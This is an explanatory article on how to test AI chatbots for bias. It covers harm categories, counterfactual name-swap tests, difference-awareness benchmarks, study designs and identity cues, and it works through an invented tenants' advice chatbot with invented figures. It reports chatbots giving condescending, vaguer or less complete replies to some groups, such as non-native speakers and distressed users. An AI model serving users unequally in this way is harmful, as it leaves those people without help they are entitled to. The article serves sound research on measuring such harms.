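# Testing AI Outputs for Misrepresentation and Unequal Treatment of User Groups

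## What bias means for the people who use an AI system

Bias in an AI system is a systematic tendency to misrepresent some groups of people or to serve some groups worse than others. Much of the early research on it concerned software that helps institutions make decisions about people, such as programs for screening job applications or approving loans. Bias takes a different form in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and people use them for help with almost anything, including a cover letter, a rash or a quarrel with a landlord. Usually the chatbot makes no decision that someone could check afterwards, and each user sees only the replies to their own messages.

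Bias in an AI system is hard for its users to notice. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, point out that anyone can join an argument about a television show or an advertisement, but AI portrayals often reach people in private exchanges that nobody else can discuss. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) acknowledges that individual users are unlikely to notice the differences its researchers looked for. A woman who gets a vaguer answer than her brother would cannot know it unless they compare answers, and even then they would learn very little because replies vary randomly.

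### Three kinds of harm

Researchers group the possible harms of bias by what people lose. The categories below follow *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026).

Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. If a chatbot writes thousands of bedtime stories set in a hospital, and nearly every doctor is a man and nearly every nurse a woman, the stories together stereotype men and women even though no single story is objectionable. Allocative harm (some authors write "allocational") occurs when a group receives less of a resource or an opportunity, such as jobs, money or care. A letting agent's software does this kind of harm if it ranks applicants for a flat lower because they have foreign surnames. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well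 for one group of users than for another, such as when a chatbot gives more wrong answers to a student who writes in a regional dialect than to other students asking the same homework questions. Ziems and colleagues report that language models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects across many tasks, including question answering and translation. They trace much of this to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

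One reply can do more than one kind of harm. Suppose a city runs an advice chatbot for tenants, and a non-native speaker asks in uneven English whether she may withhold rent until her landlord repairs the heating. The chatbot answers that legal matters can be very confusing and that she should find someone she trusts to explain them. When a native speaker asks the same question, the chatbot gives the rule, the notice period and the form. The first reply demeans the tenant by treating her as unable to follow an explanation, and it also withholds that explanation. If she then stops paying without giving notice and loses the flat, that is an allocative harm, even though the chatbot made no decision about her housing.

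The condescension in that story is realistic. Ziems and colleagues review research finding that language models can give demeaning or condescending replies to prompts in non-standard dialects. They also expect poorer service to lead to unequal wages as these tools spread through workplaces, which is plausible but much harder to measure. Keeping the categories apart is useful in practice because if a developer fixed only the chatbot's tone, it would refuse politely and the tenant would still not have the form.

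A disparity, or measured difference between groups, is also not necessarily harmful. Fazelpour and Magnani cite research in which statistical imbalances in AI portrayals did not reliably predict how the portrayals affected people's beliefs. The effect depended on who was reading and what they already thought. So counting the male doctors in bedtime stories can show a skew, but showing that the skew hurts somebody requires a separate argument or evidence.

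### The user and the person being judged

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes first-person from third-person fairness. First-person fairness is fairness toward the user in the chat, such as someone who asks a chatbot to improve her own CV. Third-person fairness is fairness toward people whom the system ranks or assesses at someone else's request, such as applicants whose CVs a recruiter has fed into a chatbot. Most earlier work was about third-person fairness. Eloundou and colleagues argue that this focus suits chatbots badly, because people may well use them more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, and because OpenAI's rules prohibit some high-stakes automated decisions.

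A tester can measure different things when an AI system screens CVs than when it redrafts them. Screening ends in a decision, so the tester can count decisions and check whether the system favours both groups at equal rates, a condition called statistical parity. Redrafting involves no such decision, so a person or a machine has to read the drafts and judge whether one group's are weaker, vaguer or more stereotyped.

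Some tasks affect both the user and other people. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user called Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. The letter also affects Emily and the university. Similarly, the invented chatbot for tenants would affect people other than its users if landlords pasted in messages from prospective tenants and asked which of them sounded reliable. Good results for tenants who ask about their own rights would be weak evidence about that second use.

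### How a chatbot gets information about its user

A chatbot can treat two users differently because of who they are only if its input differs between them. The most obvious source of such differences is the message itself. A CV has a name at the top, dialect or repeated grammatical errors suggest a background, and people often mention their age or religion. User profiles are another source. ChatGPT lets users write "custom instructions" about themselves, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name.

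The third source, memory, has grown fastest. A chatbot with memory keeps notes from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote in late 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of chats, and that name was the most common memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) later examined the contents of such notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it, and found 2,050 stored memories. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no explicit request to remember anything, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed requests phrased differently. About 28% of the memories held personal data as the law defines it, and 35% of the participants had health information stored, even though OpenAI's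 stated policy was not to store sensitive details unasked. The 28% is approximate because a language model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the system that study describes. The company's June 2026 post, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines material from many conversations into a continually updated picture of the user. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and says ChatGPT may use the name on the account. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers but leaves out race, ethnicity, religion, health and similar topics unless the user opts in. It never stores immigration status. Google's Gemini can also search a user's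 email and photos, though Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that connection is off until the user turns it on.

Even if a chatbot stores no sensitive facts about a user, the model can infer them, and they can still affect its replies. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested models on 14,000 artificial conversations built from templates. In some, the simulated user gave no personal details but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a particular group. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model had associated with the user. All three models formed such associations, especially for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had explicitly said otherwise. For example, a model could represent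 a user as a woman after he had introduced himself as a man and then talked about designing clothes. These were small open models, far behind today's leading systems, and real people do not talk in templates, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Still, a model may have inferred an attribute that does not appear on the user's memory page. Users cannot rule this out by asking the chatbot, because some models do not state a user's group even when their internal activity encodes it.

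None of this is harmful in itself. OpenAI illustrates its new memory with a question about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the user gets a general shopping list and a warning to check compatibility, but with memory, the reply names the part that fits the camera and housing the user already owns. A test that counted every difference between users as bias would wrongly flag this more useful reply. A tester who sends questions from a new, empty account is also testing a chatbot that knows less about its user than the one most regular users have.

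### Why one answer proves little

A language model generates a reply by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually draws each fragment at random according to those probabilities. The same request from the same user can therefore produce different answers on different runs. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that bias in a chatbot is statistical, meaning it is a property of the whole distribution of answers that a request can produce.

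A real user asked ChatGPT for five project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes took it one way and sometimes the other, and the proportions shifted with the name attached to the user. But even if the name had no effect and both readings were equally likely for every user, one in four pairs of replies to a woman and a man would give the woman teaching projects and the man engineering ones. A screenshot of such a pair would look like evidence of bias even though the difference arose by chance.

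The opposite error is just as easy. Suppose the invented tenants' chatbot mentions the deadline for an appeal in 90% of its replies to native speakers and in 80% of its replies to non-native speakers. A tester who compares one reply for each group gets the following, if the draws are independent:

| What the two replies show (invented figures) | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both mention the deadline, or neither does | 74% |
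| Only the native speaker's reply mentions it | 18% |
| Only the non-native speaker's reply mentions it | 8% |

If an AI system leaves a deadline out of 20% of its answers to non-native speakers and 10% of its answers to native speakers, a tester who compares one answer from each group will see no difference about three times in four. About one time in twelve, only the native speaker's answer will lack the deadline. If 10,000 people in each group asked, 2,000 non-native speakers would not be told the deadline, compared with 1,000 native speakers. None of those 2,000 could tell whether they were among the extra 1,000.

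Repeating one question many times is not enough either. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects, the gap between the two names disappeared, so a finding from one wording may not apply to others. Testers can switch off the random draw and always take the most likely fragment, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did to make their results reproducible. But they then see only one reply per wording, while ordinary users still receive the full range.

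### The experiment behind the method

Economists who studied hiring faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. A rejected applicant rarely learns who else applied, and surveys that compare black and white workers with similar qualifications omit much of what an employer sees. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose.

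Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used written CVs instead of actors. They adapted real CVs from job-search websites and randomly gave each one a name distinctive of white or African-American people. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were common among African-Americans in the records but which people did not reliably identify as African-American. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four CVs each. Two of the four, one stronger and one weaker, had white-sounding names, and the other two, also one stronger and one weaker, had African-American-sounding names.

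Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applications with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. White-sounding names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. They had assigned names to CVs at random, so differences between the applicants could not explain the gap. A better CV raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, a change that could easily be due to chance.

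Most of this was not visible in individual advertisements, though. About 88% of the employers treated the two groups equally, mainly because 83% called nobody back. About 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the others. An investigator who checked only a handful of employers would probably have found no bias, and might have found bias in the opposite direction.

The core of the design applies directly to AI systems. Eloundou and colleagues place their work in this tradition: they resubmitted users' requests to ChatGPT under different names. This is a counterfactual test, which repeats the same request and changes only the identity cue. An identity cue is anything that signals to the system, rightly or wrongly, which group a user belongs to. Chatbots are easier to test than employers in one respect, because a chatbot without memory can receive an identical request a thousand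 times. An employer who received the same CV four times under four names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different CVs and let the differences average out.

The outcome measure transfers less well to chatbots. A jobseeker either gets a callback or doesn't, and a callback has some value, even if Bertrand and Mullainathan called it a crude measure because it doesn't capture job offers or wages. A chatbot's reply is open text whose consequences depend on what the user does next, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they studied. They also replayed only the first message of each chat. The same method doesn't work for later messages, since a different first answer would have led the user to write a different second question.

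Testing an AI system by changing the name in a message has the same weaknesses as using names to study hiring. Some employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study may not have noticed the name or its racial associations, and Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. A chatbot may likewise ignore a name, or associate it with age or religion as well as race. Changing the name also leaves the rest of the message the same, so the test misses how the system responds to the way people write and what they ask about, which is the whole concern in the tenants' example.

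The conclusions also differ in scope. Researchers could draw a conclusion about hiring in two cities because they tested more than a thousand job advertisements from many employers. A thousand runs of one chatbot support a conclusion only about that version and the requests tested, and the developer may replace the version next month.

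## Stating the harm and choosing an experiment that can detect it

Testers need to decide what claim they want to test before they send a chatbot the first request. No result could show that "the chatbot is biased against immigrants" is false, because the statement doesn't specify which immigrants, what they are asking for, who they are being compared with, or how much worse their answers would have to be to count as bias.

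### From a worry to a claim

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) recommends starting from a fill-in sentence taken from earlier work on measurement: the testers want to measure some *amount* of some *concept* in some *set of outputs* from some *population*. The sentence is useful mainly because the blanks are hard to fill. For example, testers can't use "bias" as the concept until they decide whether it means insults, missing information or refusals.

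The sentence has no blank for the size of difference that would matter, although Truong and colleagues insist on thresholds elsewhere. In their example, one offensive output in a hundred may be tolerable from an all-purpose chatbot, while the same rate could disqualify a mental health service. Published tests rarely help developers set such a threshold. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of the ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 papers and found little guidance on what score should make a developer change a system or hold it back. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate products built on language models. One of them described running a measurement tool, getting a number and then having to ask, "when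 will this number become problematic?"

The tenants' advice chatbot, which is invented, shows what a complete claim looks like. A city runs the chatbot on its housing website. It uses a commercial language model, answers questions about rent, repairs, deposits and eviction, and can see the first language that users enter when they register. A caseworker at a tenants' charity notices that several clients with limited English have used the chatbot and still don't know the deadline for appealing against an eviction. She suspects that native speakers get better answers. Her suspicion becomes testable when she writes it like this:

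> The version of the chatbot now on the city's website gives less helpful replies to tenants who are non-native English speakers than to tenants who are native speakers when both groups write in English about the same housing problems. Housing advisers who do not know which group a tenant belongs to rate each reply from 1 (useless or wrong) to 5 (this tenant could act on it at once). A refusal scores 1. The average rating for non-native speakers is at least 0.20 points lower.

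The figure of 0.20 needs a reason. Suppose the advisers say that a reply usually loses a point when it lacks one necessary step, such as a form or a deadline. An average gap of 0.20 then means roughly one more missing step in every five replies, and the city decides that this is too many. Another city might choose a different figure, but it should also do so before seeing the results, because afterwards anyone can exaggerate or play down a gap.

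The rule about refusals can decide the outcome. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, point out that many fairness audits discard refusals as missing data. If the chatbot declined to discuss eviction with some non-native speakers but answered all their other questions well, such an audit would find nothing wrong. Vladimirova and colleagues also warn that testers often examine a different system from the one people use, since a product adds its own instructions, filters and personalisation to the underlying model. The claim therefore names the version on the website.

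### When equal answers are the failure

The claim is that both groups should get equally *helpful* replies, which need not be the same replies. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that research on bias in language models has largely confused the two. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on those 32, but ignoring it produces obvious mistakes, such as when Google's Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis and Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Wang and colleagues use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should.

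To measure it, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half, the right answer is that there is no difference. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear at work, and the model must choose which item the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that applies the ban equally to both is wrong about the law.

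The researchers compute two scores. Let *N* be the number of difference questions, *A* the number of those on which the model picks the right group, and *W* the number of no-difference questions on which it wrongly picks a group.

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

The second score, contextual awareness, detects models that differentiate between groups even when they shouldn't. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness. But if 1,000 questions have a right group and 1,000 don't, its contextual awareness is only 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Random guessing scores a third on both.

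In late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked fairest on popular benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness, even on matters of fact. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented would deny that either sex was overrepresented.

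Newer models still have the problem, at least when they must answer at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the four sets of questions that depend on values. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna picked the right group on 17%, 27%, 77% and 40% of the difference questions. When the researchers had it answer again, in most versions with a reminder to avoid bias, the figures dropped to 1%, 12%, 25% and 12%. A different prompt, which had the model decide whether group membership was relevant before answering, raised the original scores to 42%, 44%, 90% and 56%. But with this prompt the model also judged group membership relevant in cases where it wasn't. On questions about affirmative action, it judged membership relevant 97% of the time, when the correct share was half. Across the questions where membership matters and those where it doesn't,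 its accuracy rose on two of the sets and fell on the other two. All of these results come from single-letter answers with no room for reasoning, so they may understate how well the model does in an ordinary chat.

A low score can also reflect a disagreement about values. One value-based question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black Americans among management analysts. The answer key says yes, but someone who opposes affirmative action would say no. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise testers to use only the question sets whose values they share. They distinguish these *normative* tests from *descriptive* ones, which have a factual answer, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed contained a third kind, the *correlation* test, which doesn't specify whether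 the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, counting male doctors in bedtime stories is a correlation test until the tester specifies what the right number would be.

In the tenants' case, the law on eviction is the same for everyone, so the chatbot should state the same rule and deadline whatever the user's first language. The city also provides free interpreters for appeal hearings, which only some tenants need. A chatbot that never mentions the interpreters could give both groups identical replies and still fail the group that needs them. The advisers' scale accounts for this because advisers use it to rate whether the particular tenant could act on the reply.

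### Which differences a system may take into account

Truong and colleagues offer a more general way to decide when a disparity is unfair. They adapt a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances, which requires the tester to sort everything about a situation into three parts. The first is the harm or benefit at stake. The second is the *morally arbitrary* factors, which should make no difference to who gets it, and the third is the *morally decisive* factors, which may. A system is fair if

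$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

for every level *d* of the decisive factors and any two groups *s* and *s′*. Here *F* is the distribution of the benefit *b*. In words, people who are alike in every way that ought to matter face the same range of outcomes, with the same probabilities, whichever group they belong to.

The principle requires more than equal averages. If every native speaker got a reply worth 4, while half of the non-native speakers got a 5 and half got a 3, the averages would match but the replies would still violate the principle. A tester who cares about the tenants who get the worst replies should therefore also compare each group's share of replies that score 2 or less.

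First language is clearly an arbitrary factor in a question about eviction. The housing problem itself is decisive, since a tenant who must leave next week needs a different answer from one with a broken boiler. How clearly a person writes is harder to classify. Truong and colleagues think that proficiency in a system's main language may reasonably affect access to language-specific services but should not keep anyone from essential functions. Helping tenants find out how to appeal against an eviction is among a city's most essential services, so the caseworker treats clear writing as arbitrary too. Some messages are too unclear to answer as written, as the chatbot's supplier could point out, but the chatbot can ask what the tenant meant, as a human adviser would.

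The formula doesn't settle this argument, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that it does. Two teams could reach opposite verdicts from the same data because they disagree about what belongs in *d*, but they would at least know what they disagreed about. The factors can also be entangled. For example, reserving better service for paid subscribers shuts out poorer users, even though payment seems a fair reason for the difference.

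### What a demeaning reply does

Helpfulness ratings capture quality-of-service harm. They may miss representational harm, because a reply can contain the right form and deadline and still be condescending to the tenant. Representational harm therefore needs its own outcome, and "demeaning" is too vague a criterion for raters to use.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define representational harm more precisely by using the philosopher J. L. Austin's argument that people do things by speaking. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" involves the words, the act of making a request, and the effect, which is that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues divide a chatbot's output in the same way and define stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts.

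| Act | What the reply does | Invented reply from the tenants' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of belonging | "Tenants from your country prefer to avoid the courts, so try talking to your landlord." |
| Demeaning | Sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a mark of belonging | "This is grown-up legal language, so don't try to read it yourself." |
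| Erasing | Presents people as more alike than they are, or denies that a group or its needs exist | "Hardly anyone here needs a translated form, so we don't bother with them." |

The acts divide into about three dozen more specific patterns. Demeaning, for example, includes insulting people, comparing them to children, and praising them in ways that reduce them to their bravery. Raters will probably agree more often on whether a reply treats the tenant like a child than on whether it is demeaning. One pattern of erasing is insisting that a group should get no special treatment, so a system that always treats everyone the same can cause representational harm as well as make factual mistakes.

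Reading a chatbot's output cannot reveal every harm in the taxonomy. Some harms are effects on people, such as a group's withdrawal from public debate, and Corvi and colleagues say that these call for studies of human behaviour over time. They make an exception for the entrenchment of harmful social hierarchies, which they think happens as soon as a system produces a stereotyping, demeaning or erasing reply. That makes the harm true by definition, and it is in tension with the research mentioned earlier, in which skewed portrayals did not reliably predict what people came to believe. A cautious tester can report how often such replies occur without claiming an effect, for instance that the chatbot addressed non-native speakers like children in 6% of replies and native speakers in 1% (invented figures). The taxonomy also covers only single utterances, so it leaves out patterns such as a thousand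 inoffensive stories in which every nurse is a woman.

### Five designs and what each can show

Once the claim is on paper, the tester can look for an experiment that could prove it wrong. There are five main options.

| Design | What the testers compare | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | The system's answers and an answer key | Whether the system gets a rule or fact right, and whether an update has made it worse | How it serves its actual users |
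| Counterfactual test | Replies to the same request with different identity cues | Whether the cue changes the reply | How much worse a group fares because it asks differently |
| Analysis of real conversations | Replies that different groups received in ordinary use | How large the gaps are in practice | What causes them |
| Study with recruited participants | What people from each group get out of the same task | The joint effect of how people ask and how the system answers | Whether people do the same outside the study |
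| Live randomised product test | Outcomes for users who get different versions by chance | Whether a change helps each group | Why the groups differed in the first place |

Researchers have concentrated on the first two. Of the 367 fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 87.5% assessed the model or its outputs, and relatively few assessed interactions between the system and its users. Most of the source papers date from before 2024, so the balance may have shifted a little since.

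**Fixed question sets** take little effort to run, and anyone can use the same one on a new model. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed in mid-2024 wanted to use them but mostly couldn't. Every interviewee had rejected at least one published tool, usually because it didn't measure what it was supposed to or didn't fit their product. One had opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of the examples merely contained gendered words. Half were uneasy about using public test sets at all, because developers rarely disclose their training data and a model may already have seen the answers. Another worked for a company that wanted a short list of cases "that should not fail if we change anything", but had no good way to extract one from a large benchmark. Some interviewees put off measuring harms they had no idea how to fix, which is understandable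 for a busy team but leaves the severity of those harms unknown. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, since emails to 73 strangers produced only one of the interviews. Scores on fixed sets are also fragile. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that superficial changes to the answer format could even reverse the direction of a measured bias.

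A set of fifty questions about local housing law would still be useful to the city, because if the chatbot gets the appeal deadline wrong for everybody, there is no point in studying which users it gives the deadline to.

**Counterfactual tests** are suited to checking whether a system reacts to who somebody is, but the result depends on which outcome the tester measures. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), researchers requested career advice on behalf of people with different identities, using 30 prompts for each group. A tester who counted only refusals would have found equal treatment, but one comparison showed less positive wording for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men. This evidence is weak, because it was one of several comparisons and its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and more positive wording doesn't necessarily make an answer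 better. The result can also depend on how the tester signals a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) suggests that this choice can affect replies more than the group itself does.

**Studies with recruited participants** can examine both how people from a group write to the system and what they do with its answers. They cost more, and participants given a made-up problem may not behave like tenants who are about to lose a flat.

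**Live randomised product tests** need the cooperation of whoever runs the system. The city could give a random half of its users a version that offers an interpreter, then compare how many people in each language group file their appeal on time. Since assignment is random, the city can attribute a difference in filing rates to the new version. Nobody can assign first languages at random, though, so the result wouldn't explain the original gap. The city could instead hide the first-language field from the chatbot for a random half of users, which would amount to a counterfactual test on real cases. Some tenants would then get the worse version while facing eviction, so the city would need a rule for stopping early.

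### Real conversations: the audit of AI companions

**Analysis of real conversations** is the only one of the five designs that looks at a system as people already use it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how three chatbots respond when users are distressed or ask for help with personal struggles. Users of Replika and Character.AI, which people use for companionship, donated 553 transcripts. The researchers kept 145 after removing chats that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's own life. The conversations with the third chatbot, GPT-4.1, were less natural because they came from 110 people recruited to talk to it every week for four weeks. In total there were about 47,000 turns of conversation.

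The researchers sorted users' messages into five kinds, such as distress about an outside event, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, emotional validation or a follow-up question. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. Overall, though, this method predicted replies about as well as simple smoothed frequencies did.

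When users told GPT-4.1 about distress with an outside cause, it asked those who scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness a follow-up question 27 percentage points less often than other users. If that is right, the users who most need a follow-up question are less likely to get one. But the researchers made 518 such comparisons between groups and treat nearly all of them as exploratory. Five differences survived their strictest statistical correction, all of them between conversations on different topics rather than between users of different sex, age or state of mind. For instance, on ordinary messages, Character.AI gave advice 46 percentage points less often in personal conversations than in conversations about coding.

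Unsurprisingly, people who ask about code get more advice. Chu and colleagues conclude that on both companion products, what users bring to a conversation affects the replies more than who the users are. This matters when choosing a design because a counterfactual test holds the request fixed, so it could not have found this effect.

The audit can't explain the differences it found. GPT-4.1 may have asked the high-risk users fewer questions because something in their messages made it less likely to probe, or because they wrote more and left less to ask about. Chu and colleagues say their estimates support claims about how the systems respond, but not why. Donated transcripts are also limited because people choose which conversations to share, and will probably not share one they are ashamed of.

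The city's own logs would have the same flaw. If non-native speakers got lower-rated replies, that might be because they rent from worse landlords and ask about harder cases. The caseworker's claim is about tenants with the *same* housing problems, so she needs a design that holds the housing problem constant while letting people write as they normally do.

### Splitting the gap between the cue and the requests

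She can get one by combining a participant study with a counterfactual test. Native and non-native speakers read the same descriptions of housing problems, and each person writes to the chatbot about them in their own words. The testers then send the native speakers' requests a second time, with the first-language field in the user's profile changed from English to another language. The advisers rate all the replies. The averages, which are invented, come out like this:

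- native speakers' requests with a native profile: 4.20
- the same requests with a non-native profile: 4.15
- non-native speakers' own requests with a non-native profile: 3.90

The total gap is 4.20 − 3.90 = 0.30, more than the 0.20 the city had decided would matter. Changing the profile accounts for 4.20 − 4.15 = 0.05 of it, and the remaining 4.15 − 3.90 = 0.25 comes from the requests. A non-native speaker might write that the landlord "say I go end of month" and leave out that he handed over a written notice. The chatbot then replies with general remarks about moving out.

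A tester who ran only the counterfactual test would have found a gap of 0.05, well under the threshold, and might have told the city that its chatbot was fair. The test would have been sound, but it would have missed the other 0.25 of the 0.30 gap. Whether that 0.25 counts as unfair depends on the earlier decision about clear writing. Anyone who regards clear writing as a morally decisive factor will count at most 0.05 as unfair, while the caseworker will count the full 0.30.

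Economists face the same difficulty with hiring. The experiments with names on CVs leave out the effect of earlier discrimination on real applicants' CVs. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish this indirect effect, which they call systemic, from the direct effect of group identity. One of their field experiments shows how racial discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas works, their research indicates that traditional estimates sometimes miss most of the total discrimination. The same arithmetic applies to the chatbot, although the parallel is imperfect because a tenant's English is not usually the result of discrimination.

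The arithmetic has a catch. The testers changed the profile first and the requests second, and they could have gone the other way. That would require a fourth average, for non-native speakers' own requests sent with a native profile. Suppose it is 4.00:

| Average helpfulness (invented) | Native profile | Non-native profile |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' requests | 4.20 | 4.15 |
| Non-native speakers' requests | 4.00 | 3.90 |

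Changing the requests first now accounts for 4.20 − 4.00 = 0.20, and changing the profile afterwards accounts for 4.00 − 3.90 = 0.10. The total is still 0.30, but the profile's share has doubled because the profile matters more for one set of requests than for the other. This could easily happen in practice, since a vague question gives a chatbot more reason to rely on assumptions about the person asking than a clear, complete one does. If the fourth average had been 3.95, changing the profile would have lowered the average score by 0.05 for both sets of requests, and the order would have made no difference.

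Published studies that split a disparity into direct and systemic parts usually calculate them in one order, set by convention. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the definitions of Bohren and colleagues to the earnings of Black and white Americans. The direct part is the effect of changing a person's race while holding background characteristics at the white group's level. The systemic part is the effect of then changing the background characteristics while holding race fixed. The paper estimated a direct effect of $2,230 a year and a total effect of $3,740. Holding background characteristics at the Black group's level to calculate the direct part might have divided the same total differently.

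The right order depends on what the city wants to know. If it wants to know what a fluent writer loses by registering another first language, the answer is 0.05. If it wants to know how much non-native speakers would gain if it deleted the first-language field, the answer is 0.10, because those tenants would still write their own requests. Some analysts average the two orders instead of choosing one, which here gives 0.075 for the profile and 0.225 for the requests, but 0.075 is not the answer to either question.

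The fourth average takes little extra work to get, since the requests already exist and only the profile has to change, but it is harder to interpret than the other three. Even with a native profile, a learner's mistakes may reveal that the writer is not a native speaker, and even small models can infer a user's group from indirect hints. When the requests change first, some of the 0.20 attributed to them may therefore come from the chatbot responding to the writer's inferred group. The testers could have an editor correct the grammar of the non-native speakers' requests without adding any facts, and then send them again. If the scores rose, the testers would know that the original wording had lowered them, but not whether the chatbot had misunderstood the messages or had understood them and given their writers a simpler answer.

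## Signalling which group a user belongs to

The caseworker's counterfactual test changes one field in a tenant's profile. She could have signalled the tenant's first language in other ways, such as a foreign name, a learner's grammar or the sentence "English is not my first language". Testers usually choose one cue and report the result as the effect of belonging to the group. This is justified only if other cues would give the same result, and researchers who have compared cues find that they often don't.

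### Six cues and what comes with them

| Cue | How testers insert it | How often it occurs in real use | What else it may bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | A note such as "User name is Tyrone" before the request | Often, through accounts, memories and documents | Social class, age, religion, national origin |
| Stated identity | "I am a Black woman" in the message, or a note to the same effect | Seldom, when identity has no bearing on the question | An apparent wish for tailored advice |
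| Dialect | A rewritten request | Whenever speakers write as they talk | Reading level, formality, region |
| Earlier conversation | A past chat placed before the request | In every message after the first | Topic, length, tone |
| Stored profile | Notes about the user among the system's instructions | In products with memory | Wealth, irrelevant detail, length |
| Voice | A recording, or a cloned or altered voice | In every spoken request | Pitch, speed, the individual speaker |

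A first name is a realistic but imprecise signal of a user's group. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues took names from three published lists. One list of Black men's names includes Jerome and Maurice, the two that Bertrand and Mullainathan had dropped as unreliable cues. Another list includes Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa, and its white names include Yitzchok and Niamh. The third list's names for Black women include Bessie, Hattie and Minnie, which suggest an older person. Names also hint at social class, so if a chatbot gives Tyrone worse advice than Todd, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to race or to class. Some groups have no distinctive names, so Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used unisex names for non-binary people in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different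 Results*. They warn that such a name doesn't mean that its owner is non-binary.

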